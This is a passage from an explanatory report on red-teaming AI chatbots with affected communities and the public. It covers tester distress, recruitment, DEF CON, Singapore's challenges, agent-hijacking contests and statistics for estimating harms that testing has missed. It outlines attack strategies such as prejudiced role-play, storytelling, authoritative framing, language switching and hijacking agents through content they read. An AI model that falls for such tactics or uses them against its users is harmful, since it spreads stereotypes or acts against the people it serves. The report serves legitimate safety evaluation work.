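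The shortage of testers affected this study too. Anyanwu and colleagues couldn't find enough qualified people to translate the requests into Yoruba from scratch, so a native-speaking linguist corrected a machine translation. Translated requests are limited to harms that someone thought of in English. More than half of the 400 requests were new and concerned Nigeria specifically, which reduces this problem, but Yoruba speakers who started in their own language might have tried different requests.

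### What the work does to testers

The best evidence on how people red-team AI systems for stereotypes about themselves, and how doing so harms them, comes from South Korea. Many Koreans look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul, and the word for these universities, *jibangdae*, is often derogatory. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to make a chatbot belittle people like them.

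The researchers advertised on two online forums and heard from 117 people. They asked volunteers to describe their experience of the stereotype, to make sure it was relevant, and gave them a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven people who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and told them where to find counselling.

Each participant then had 45 minutes with a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. Most had never done anything like this, so the researchers supplied templates, such as one telling the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and participants filled in details from their own lives. One tutor had heard that parents in a certain area hire only students from prestigious universities, so he staged a scene in which a parent gossips about an applicant after an interview. Another participant moved the same basic role-play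 from a job interview to an online forum and then to a blind date.

Experience also helped participants decide what to ask next. When an answer made them uncomfortable in a familiar way, they took it as a sign that their approach was working and pursued it further. They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, with another 14 unclear. Playing a prejudiced character was the most popular strategy and worked in 26 of 37 attempts. The participants decided what counted as success, so these rates aren't comparable with those of other studies.

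Before and after the task, the participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and how they saw themselves and their group. The results were mixed:

- Distress and negative feelings rose sharply.
- Stigma consciousness, the expectation that others will judge you by your group, also rose.
- Collective self-esteem, a person's regard for their own group, fell.
- Personal self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly.

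The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of these changes, because it barely reached statistical significance and the study made ten such comparisons.

Some participants took the chatbot's insults as the honest opinion of society, because it had learnt from so many people's writing. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Even a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call him inferior.

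Yet most were glad they had taken part and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. They liked being able to talk openly about a prejudice they normally kept quiet about, and several felt they were protecting others. Nobody reported lasting distress when the researchers offered further help.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, which limits what we can conclude. The distress may have come from seeing an attack on one's own identity, or from reading abuse of any kind, doing a tiring task, or answering questions about stigma shortly beforehand. Having a group of Seoul graduates do the same work would have helped to separate these causes. It would also have shown whether outsiders could find the same failures, which the participants thought they couldn't. Kim and colleagues also didn't follow participants over time, and they excluded people who seemed most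 at risk, so an unscreened group might fare worse.

Other research makes it plausible that red-teaming is stressful for anyone who does it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare red-teamers with content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts for social media companies. Unlike moderators, red-teamers help create the material they see, and may have to think like a racist or an abuser to do so. In an experiment the paper cites, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when they could communicate with her only by text.

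Red-teaming doesn't distress everyone who does it. Anthropic surveyed the crowdworkers in its early red-teaming research and found that they felt positive about the task, but Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. These people did different work for different lengths of time, so the findings don't contradict each other. They also don't provide a reliable estimate of how common serious harm is.

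How many testers use counselling isn't a reliable measure of harm either. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, criticise the idea that an event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People may stay away because of stigma, pressure to keep working or fear for their jobs. In the Punjab part of the image study, the only site where the organisers had budgeted for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service. This suggests that many testers will accept help when it is easy to get, though it doesn't mean that 39% were harmed.

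### Choosing and looking after participants

An organiser should start by using the threat model to decide which groups to invite. For a housing-benefit chatbot, these would include people at risk of eviction and people who apply in a second language. Broad categories can hide problems that affect people who belong to more than one group. In STAR, neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped answers, but some combinations did. The model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A cohort with some women and some people of colour might still contain no women of colour.

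How many people to invite from each group depends on whether the organiser wants to discover problems or measure differences between groups. One person may be enough to discover a problem, as with the student who objected to the handshake. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in STAR, where members flagged 50% of the hate speech conversations and outsiders 41%, an organiser would need roughly 480 independent ratings from each side. Ten people rating 48 conversations each would fall short, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. In most exercises it makes more sense to invite several members of each group, so that they can disagree, and not to treat the result as a measurement.

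Who gets recruited depends heavily on the intermediary. Universities gave the image study hundreds of testers in places where AI companies seldom recruit, but students are younger and better educated than most of their neighbours. Even with a large budget, Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned. An organiser who can't recruit enough people from some groups should report which ones, since readers may otherwise assume that the system works well for them.

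Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies may rely unfairly on their own minority staff instead of bringing in outsiders, and point out that employees may not be able to refuse. Students whose lecturers supervise the testing could feel a similar pressure, even though the image study let them drop out without consequences.

Consent means more if people know what they are agreeing to. The Korean researchers warned volunteers about offensive content in the advertisement and explained the risks again just before the session. They also promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, so nobody had to keep going for the money. Screening for trauma is sensible when the content will be about the tester's own identity, but it may exclude the people whom the prejudice has hurt most, who may know things about it that others don't. An organiser could interview them about what to test without asking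 them to provoke the abuse.

The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. STAR paid people for their time at a local living wage or more, so they had no reason to rush. In Ghana and Nigeria, the universities paid students per prompt. Paying per prompt is easier to administer, but it rewards people for sending many similar prompts and gives them little reason to spend an hour on a difficult one.

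Budgets should include support for testers from the start. Kim and colleagues had staff with counselling training watch for distress, and they gave participants a break and a debriefing afterwards. They recommend teaching testers beforehand that a chatbot can sound authoritative and be wrong, which might have helped the participants who took its insults as society's view of them. They also suggest counting good answers as findings, so that testers can succeed even when the system doesn't insult them. They didn't test any of these measures separately, so we don't know which ones work.

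The organiser can also reduce the burden by dividing up the work. In STAR, members of a group were no better than outsiders at provoking a harm that someone else had specified, but they judged hate speech differently. This suggests that members should judge the answers and help choose what to test, while outsiders or language models write most of the attacks. Judging still exposes people to abuse. Some of the Korean participants valued the chance to attack the system themselves, so members who want to write attacks should be able to.

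### A say in the outcome

A harder objection is that inviting affected people may be tokenism. They relive bad experiences, and the company gets free or cheap insight and can cite their involvement to reassure people at launch, but the product stays the same. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative, and that volunteers' findings have no effect without the company's goodwill. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research on participatory evaluation which found that organisers often consult people without giving them any power over decisions.

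The studies described here offer a partial answer. The students in Ghana and India could name harms that the official categories left out, and the universities could adapt recruitment and pay to local conditions. Many of the Korean participants said they felt more capable and more critical of AI afterwards. These are real benefits, but feeling more capable did not necessarily give participants any influence over the systems. One Korean participant hoped that her hurt would make AI "more ethically robust", but the researchers couldn't promise her that because they don't run ChatGPT or Gemini.

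A developer can promise more, because it controls the product. Before the exercise starts, it could let participants help decide which harms matter most, and it could commit to telling them what it did about each finding, with reasons when it did nothing. It could also pay some of them to test any fixes. If it isn't willing to do any of this, people who have already been harmed by a prejudice have good reason to decline.

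## Opening the tests to the public

An open call can bring in far more testers than an organiser could recruit one by one, but the organiser doesn't choose who they are. People join because they have heard about the event, have the time and like trying to break things, and they may not be the people the system would harm. They also test whatever interests them, so an organiser who wants particular harms tested has to steer them with instructions and rewards.

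In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend using public testers in addition to experts. They expect the public to run into everyday failures and unplanned uses that experts wouldn't consider, especially in other languages and cultures. Three of them work for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public exercises, so they have a stake in the idea.

The 26 practitioners and participants interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* disagreed about opening the tests to the public. A specialist in AI governance complained that developers were relying on members of the public with no training in testing. Another interviewee, who audits algorithms, thought experts were the less representative group, because anyone can use these tools. Both views are reasonable because training matters most for attacks that take skill, while ordinary users may be better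 at noticing problems in everyday use.

### DEF CON 2023

Humane Intelligence ran the DEF CON exercise in Las Vegas in August 2023 with SeedAI, another nonprofit, and the conference's AI Village. A week beforehand, the three groups expected more than 3,000 people, including some from organisations that seldom have a say in new technology, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*.

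According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states. The slides give no breakdown by age, race or language, so we can't tell how closely the other participants resembled the general public, though people who go to hacker conferences are an unusual group.

Participants had 50 minutes at a time with models from eight developers, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They chose from 21 tasks, which the organisers had linked to the principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. These are some of the tasks, with the number of conversations participants held about each:

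| Task | What the participant had to get the model to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Demographic negative biases | Assert that some group of people is less valuable than others | 773 |
| Multilingual inconsistencies | Do something harmful in another language that it doesn't do in English | 414 |
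| Citizen rights misinformation | Give false information about US citizens' rights that could affect what someone does | 275 |
| Overcorrection | Answer similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 |

The credit card task attracted twelve times as many conversations as the overcorrection task. The credit card task was easy to understand, and nobody could dispute a success. For overcorrection, participants had to show the model's answers about both groups, which took longer and left more room for argument. But the counts are only a rough guide to interest, since some people may have held many conversations because they kept failing.

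Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted their conversations for grading, and judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. Accepted submissions earned points, as in a hacking contest, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary of the results. The most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a subject, were hard to distinguish from normal use. A user who innocently mentions an opinion may therefore get agreement instead of the facts. When users wrote aggressively, the models mostly matched their tone, but in a few cases calmed things down.

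These findings describe the eight models as a group, because the data didn't show which company's model gave each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with additional safeguards. People from Google and Cohere, two of the companies that provided models, helped write the report, although it describes its analysis as independent.

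Researchers from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, watched the event. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, point out that fixing the tasks in advance ruled out finding harms the organisers hadn't thought of. Some participants doubted that it was red-teaming. But Friedler and colleagues also think red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, such as a leaked card number, and works poorly for contested ideas such as fairness. It is hard to look for unforeseen harms while also agreeing on what counts as a flaw, because a task precise enough for judges to grade thousands of submissions will usually describe a harm somebody already knows about.

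The grading rules further limited which failures qualified. In five of the 21 tasks, a false statement counted only if judges could check it on Wikipedia. In an interview for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, one student at the event said she had asked a model about her small home town in India and got a generic answer. A varied crowd ought to be good at finding such gaps, but in those five tasks participants couldn't use knowledge that wasn't on Wikipedia.

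In 2024, the AI Village changed the goal from finding one-off jailbreaks to finding major flaws, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

### Countries and languages

People can join an online event without traveling to Las Vegas. In autumn 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence held one that was open to all US residents, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Participation was still limited to people who heard about it and wanted to join.

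Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, focused on languages, which had accounted for only about 2% of the conversations at DEF CON. It held its first exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. In workshops beforehand, testers helped identify the three most worrying kinds of bias in each of nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*.

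GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* (2025) reports that more than 50 invited people then tested the models Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. These experts in culture, languages or AI looked for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. In December the agency opened the same challenge to the online public, and more than 300 people from seven of the countries took part.

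The invited testers averaged up to 20 successful prompts each, compared with just over one accepted submission per person at DEF CON. This suggests that a small, well-prepared group can supply plenty of material, though the tasks and grading were too different to prove that experts are more productive. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* (2025) reports that the exercise revealed significant socio-economic bias, especially in languages other than English.

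For the 2026 exercise, the agency switched from testing for stereotypes to testing whether applications leak data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, a spokesperson for the agency warns that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch language or script, or use local slang. GPT-4o Mini's results in Yoruba support this warning. GovInsider describes the 2026 participants as experts, so the exercise was more regional than public.

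### Contests for money

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs an online contest platform called the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched the platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants could win the prizes by hijacking AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) through material the agents encounter while working.

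People without a technical background can enter, and the best performer in the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people engaged. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites top performers to help with real-world tests.

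Gray Swan gives public entrants only models with safeguards. In private contests, it sometimes provides models without them to people whom it has vetted and who have signed non-disclosure agreements. On the public platform, a person has to direct every agent under test, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

A contest like this is a good test of whether defences hold up against skilled and motivated attackers, but it is poorly suited to finding other harms. The sponsors develop AI models and are paying to learn about hijacking, so a contestant who noticed that an agent gave disabled people bad advice would presumably win nothing.

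### What the public may decide

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on observation of three public events as well as the interviews. One of the organisations behind it, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped with DEF CON. Organisers want the public to find flaws and to produce prompts and answers that developers can use to test or train later models. Many also hope that participants will learn how AI systems fail. One interviewee thought that making a model say whatever you want is a good way to learn not to trust it.

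Participants mostly liked learning and meeting people who knew more than they did. A community college student at DEF CON welcomed the chance to make AI development fairer, but worried that the companies looked generous while collecting valuable data from people who might not realise what they were giving away.

Teaching people about AI and finding its flaws can require different events. In Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and a local group called Black Tech Street combined red-teaming with practical uses of AI, such as writing a launch plan for a business. One participant found the event too advanced for a room of beginners and wanted to build up skills gradually. An event that starts with the basics may teach people a lot but reveal few new flaws for the developer to fix.

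An interviewee who had helped organise a public event thought the public doesn't want to be involved in the details of AI development, only to be protected. The DEF CON exercise fits this view fairly well. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and how, but the organisers set the tasks, judges decided what counted as a success, and the companies decided what to change. Singapore's testers had more influence because they helped choose the biases to look for, but they also had no authority over what the developers did next.

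Outsiders got a lasting resource from DEF CON. The organisers published a dataset of conversations, which became the basis for a bug bounty in 2024. An interviewee who had tested a model in another exercise got less from it. The developers said they might update their safety filters, but he never learnt whether they had.

### How instructions and rewards steer testers

Anthropic told the crowdworkers in its early red-teaming research to make the AI "behave badly" and left them to judge what was harmful. Some interviewees for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* favoured this approach because testers might find harms that nobody had considered. One added that it makes little sense to recruit people for their different values and then tell them which values to apply.

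Without a list of harms, testers may leave some known harms untested. A list helps with this, but it also limits people's imagination. One practitioner noticed that testers who have a list tend to fall back on it, even when the organiser encourages them to look further.

Pay also affects the results. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a chosen letter, for one group after another. This let them write more attacks and earn more, but they gave little thought to whether the attacks were useful.

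Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions and conditions varied in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm and incentives. Some exercises gave testers half an hour and others two weeks. Two teams looking for the same harm in the same system might have given their testers almost completely different instructions.

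The second part of the study was a simulation with no human testers. Feffer and colleagues took instructions written for people by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added one particular lethal threat.

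This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote and refined 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers tried each attack on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
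| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples had the largest effect, making the success rate one and a half times as high. Formal definitions of harm seemed to lower it, perhaps because they made refusals more likely. More detail about the harm had no consistent effect. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best.

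The kind of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the model under attack did. Switching to a different kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to a different model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The main patterns also held when the researchers used a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

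The evidence about examples, definitions and length is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers varied only the harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, and there were only five of these, so some other difference between them could explain the results. Together, the four features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. The researchers also used a single AI judge and counted all successes equally, however serious the harm.

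People may respond differently from a language model. They get bored, compete for prizes and ask the organiser what a task means. A definition that makes a model refuse might also help a person. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't replace research with human testers.

They also conclude that the range of harms a test covers depends largely on how it is designed. This is plausible, since testers may never look for a harm that the instructions leave out, but the main results measure how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms they revealed. Their advice to publish the instructions along with the results is sound even if the effects are modest. If a developer reports that successful attacks fell from 19% to 15% between two exercises, readers need to know whether the model improved or the instructions changed.

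### Choosing a format

Suppose a city wants the public to test its housing-benefit chatbot. An open call makes sense if the city wants to hear about uses it hasn't thought of and the chatbot is safe for strangers to try. If the city needs Somali speakers or people who have faced eviction, it should invite them directly. It can also do both, as Singapore did in its first exercise.

The city should find out early who is taking part, for example by asking volunteers whether they have claimed housing benefit and which languages they speak. If only two of the first 300 have ever made a claim, advertising again in the same places is unlikely to help. Tenants' groups and housing charities would be better places to recruit.

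If the city wants both free exploration and set tasks, such as checking for wrong appeal deadlines, it is probably best to start with exploration, before a list of tasks gives people fixed ideas about what to look for. If most participants then choose the same easy task, the city can limit the number of attempts or assign tasks itself, as STAR did with its computer-generated instructions.

Paying people for their time makes it easier for those on low incomes to take part. Points and prizes attract competitive people and may cost less, but they encourage testers to do whatever earns the most points. If 200 of 250 submissions use the same trick with different names, the scoring probably rewards repetition. The city could give full points only for the first report of each problem, but it should keep the rest, because they may show that the problem affects several kinds of user. Testers may also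 repeat each other because there is little left to find.

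## Estimating what the testers have not found

When testers stop finding new problems, there may be few left, or these testers may be unlikely to run into the rest. An organiser can use simple probability to work out how much confidence a clean result justifies and when more testing of the same kind would waste money.

### How often a rare harm appears in tests

Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The probability that a randomly chosen conversation does not contain it is 1 − p. The probability that none of n independent, randomly chosen conversations contains it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Engineers use the same formula to judge how many of a medical device's usability problems a group of test participants has found, as Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting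 medical devices*.

If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, 5,000 tests have only a 39% chance of revealing it, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the harm doesn't exist. An upper limit on how common it could still be is the rate p at which n tests would all miss it 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p gives roughly p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 5,000 tests that find nothing, the limit is about 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000 conversations.

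| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Highest rate still plausible if the tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends the rule of three when a study reports no side effects, but also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same check matters for chatbots, because if testers recognise only half of the wrong answers they see, the chance of catching the harm in 5,000 tests falls from 39% to 22%.

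Users hold far more conversations than testers do. With 10 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs in one of every 10,000 would occur 1,000 times a day. If 1% of the people affected reported it, the developer would receive 10 reports a day, although some groups report much less than others. Ten reports could be enough to expose the problem, but the harm would already have occurred 1,000 times.

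In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model's answers to the same question vary, so they estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each test question and selected the ten riskiest. On suitable logarithmic scales, the risk of the riskiest question rises along a nearly straight line as the number of questions grows, so they extended the line to much larger numbers of questions.

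When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the riskiest question were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that test questions resemble the ones people will ask after release. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all the questions and the researchers split them into test and "deployment" sets, so the assumption held by design.

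A forecast doesn't show what the failure will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for building a tool that produces realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until it has enough genuine examples and then trains on those. The baseline still requires waiting for the behaviour to occur.

### The chance of leaving out a group

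The same formula applies to choosing people. If an organiser draws 100 testers at random from a system's users, the chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users is 0.98^100, or 13%. Another 27% of the time, the draw includes exactly one member, so there is no other member who might disagree with them. The organiser would need 149 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one member. If there are ten separate groups of this size, 100 random testers will leave out at least one group 77% of the time.

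Reserving places for a group makes a cohort more likely to find harms that only the group's members can encounter. Suppose each member who tests the system has a one-in-five chance of encountering such a harm. A random cohort of 100 testers has a 33% chance of finding it, and reserving ten of those places for the group raises the chance to 89%. This slightly reduces the chance of finding harms that only other users encounter. If each of those users who tests the system has a 2% chance of encountering such a harm, the cohort's chance of finding it falls from 86% to 84%.

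But when the organiser reserves 10% of the testing places for a group that makes up 2% of users, the overall failure rate no longer describes the typical user. The organiser then has to report the group's results separately or give them less weight in the average.

A clean overall result can also hide how little testing a group received. If 5,000 conversations reveal no failures but only 100 were in Somali, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate in Somali at 3%, fifty times the limit for the whole set. The same problem arises in drug safety, where Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that an average across all patients can mask important differences, such as those between men and women or between age groups.

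### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes one value of p, but some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has two flaws, one that half of all testers notice and one that only 1% notice. Ten testers will almost certainly find the first and probably miss the second, so they can expect to find about 55% of the flaws. The formula gives 95% if we use the average p, 25.5%. Vandewalle and colleagues point out that using an average this way always makes testing look more complete than it is.

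The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, tells manufacturers that none of the formula's usual assumptions reflects the real world. It still recommends at least 15 participants for usability tests, based on an experiment in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Random samples of 15 of those people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. These percentages leave out any problems that all 60 people missed. A chatbot that accepts any sentence in any language also gives people many more ways to go wrong than a device with a few buttons, so a minimum of 15 testers would be a poor rule for AI.

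Skilled red-teamers look for weak points rather than sampling conversations at random. A good attack can trigger, half the time, a failure that ordinary users see once in 10,000 conversations. Five attempts then have a 97% chance of revealing it. For a harm that attackers cause deliberately, a few hours with an expert may reveal more than thousands of ordinary conversations. But the expert's success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will come to harm.

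Tests can also be less independent than they look. If 50 people each try 100 small variations on one idea, they have explored about 50 ideas, and the 39% chance that the formula gives for 5,000 tests could be far too high.

More tests don't help when none of the testers can encounter the harm. If p is zero for everyone in the cohort, the chance of finding the harm, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is zero however large n is. This happens when no tester speaks the language in which the system fails, has the illness it gives bad advice about, or uses it for the months the harm takes to develop.

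### Causes of missed harms

Sorting missed harms by cause helps because each cause needs a different remedy. The examples below are for a city's housing-benefit chatbot.

| Cause | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is rare | The chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Many more tests, or an expert who can guess what triggers it |
| It affects a specific group | The chatbot misunderstands a Somali expression for eviction | Testers from that group |
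| It develops slowly | A tenant comes to rely on the chatbot and stops seeing a human adviser | A trial that follows the same people for months |
| It depends on the setting | An abusive partner reads the tenant's conversations on a shared phone | Tests in people's homes, or interviews about how they would use it |
| A later update creates it | A new version forgets an exemption that the old one applied correctly | Repeating the tests after every update |

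Drug trials miss side effects for several of the same reasons. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* explains that trials are relatively small and short and strictly limit who may take part. This makes it hard to detect reactions that are rare or slow to appear, and drug interactions in patients with complicated conditions.

Testing more people can give false reassurance if they are the wrong people. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes an example from pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Decades after doctors began using them, a study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Further tests on light-skinned people would only have confirmed that the devices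 worked well for that group.

Some harms to a group don't involve an attack or even an offensive word. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A tester who only tries to make the model say something abusive would miss this.

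Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming results describe a system at one point in time and may no longer apply after it changes. For example, no amount of testing on the previous version of ChatGPT could have revealed what the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would do.

Testers can miss a failure for several reasons at once. If a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations in a language that accounts for 2% of use, it occurs in 1 of 50,000 conversations overall, and 5,000 tests drawn from all conversations have about a 10% chance of catching it. The same number of tests in that language would have a 99% chance, so choosing the right language can improve the odds far more than doubling the number of tests.

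### Findings that appear only once

An organiser can get some idea of how many flaws remain from how often testers report the same ones. Suppose the city's testers submit 200 findings, which staff sort into 30 distinct flaws, 12 of them reported only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next finding will reveal a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported once by the total number of findings. Here that is 12/200, or about 6%.

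The estimate can be justified by picking one of the 200 findings at random and asking whether its flaw would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. It would be new only if no other finding reports it, which is true of 12 of the 200. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this kind of estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool bombards a program with altered inputs to make it crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 of the paths the tool had found through the program had come up only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After another 12 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, which gave the researcher running the tool a reason to stop. The time since the last discovery varied too much to provide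 one.

Many flaws can remain even when the chance of finding a new one is low, if each is hard for these testers to find. Böhme also uses a formula from ecology that estimates the number of undiscovered species from how many have been seen exactly once and exactly twice. For the city's chatbot, it gives an estimate of at least 12 flaws beyond the 30 the testers found. Like any simple count of flaws, the estimates ignore severity.

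Small samples make the estimate unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on its error for independent samples. With 200 findings, the bound guarantees only that the estimate will be within 36 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. With 20,000, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points. The typical error is smaller than these margins, but an organiser with 200 findings shouldn't rely much on the difference between an estimate of 6% and one of 10%.

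Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. They call it a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of runs, so a developer can't treat the estimate from a single exercise as a safe maximum.

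The estimate applies to users only if the findings come from ordinary use. If they come from red-teamers, it gives the chance that the next finding by similar red-teamers will be new. Böhme's results apply only to inputs that his tool could generate. For the estimate to hold, the system also has to stay the same, and staff have to be consistent about when two findings count as the same flaw.

Testers' incentives can make the estimate misleading. If a contest rewards only the first report of each flaw, testers may not submit duplicates. Every flaw then appears once and the estimate is 100%, however thorough the testing was. If testers copy a popular trick, nearly every finding is a repeat and the estimate falls towards zero, although most of the system may be unexplored. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas consider public bug archives unsuitable because people file most bugs only once, no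 matter how many users encounter them. They recommend data that software collects automatically, such as crash records, but those wouldn't show that a chatbot gave a wrong deadline.

A flaw or situation that has come up only once may still need more testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. For the chatbot, the city might count any type of claim with fewer than 20 test conversations as a blind spot.

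### Whether automated red-teaming can replace people

Automated methods can run far more tests than people can, and they usually find more flaws when somebody has already specified what to look for. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its automated method found nearly four times as many flaws as human experts with the same number of queries.

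*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) also found that people who automated their attacks solved more security challenges than people who worked by hand, though manual attackers were sometimes much faster on tasks that needed a creative idea. Participants chose their own methods, so part of the advantage may come from better hackers being more likely to automate. Still, relying on people alone would be hard to justify for attacks with a clear definition of success.

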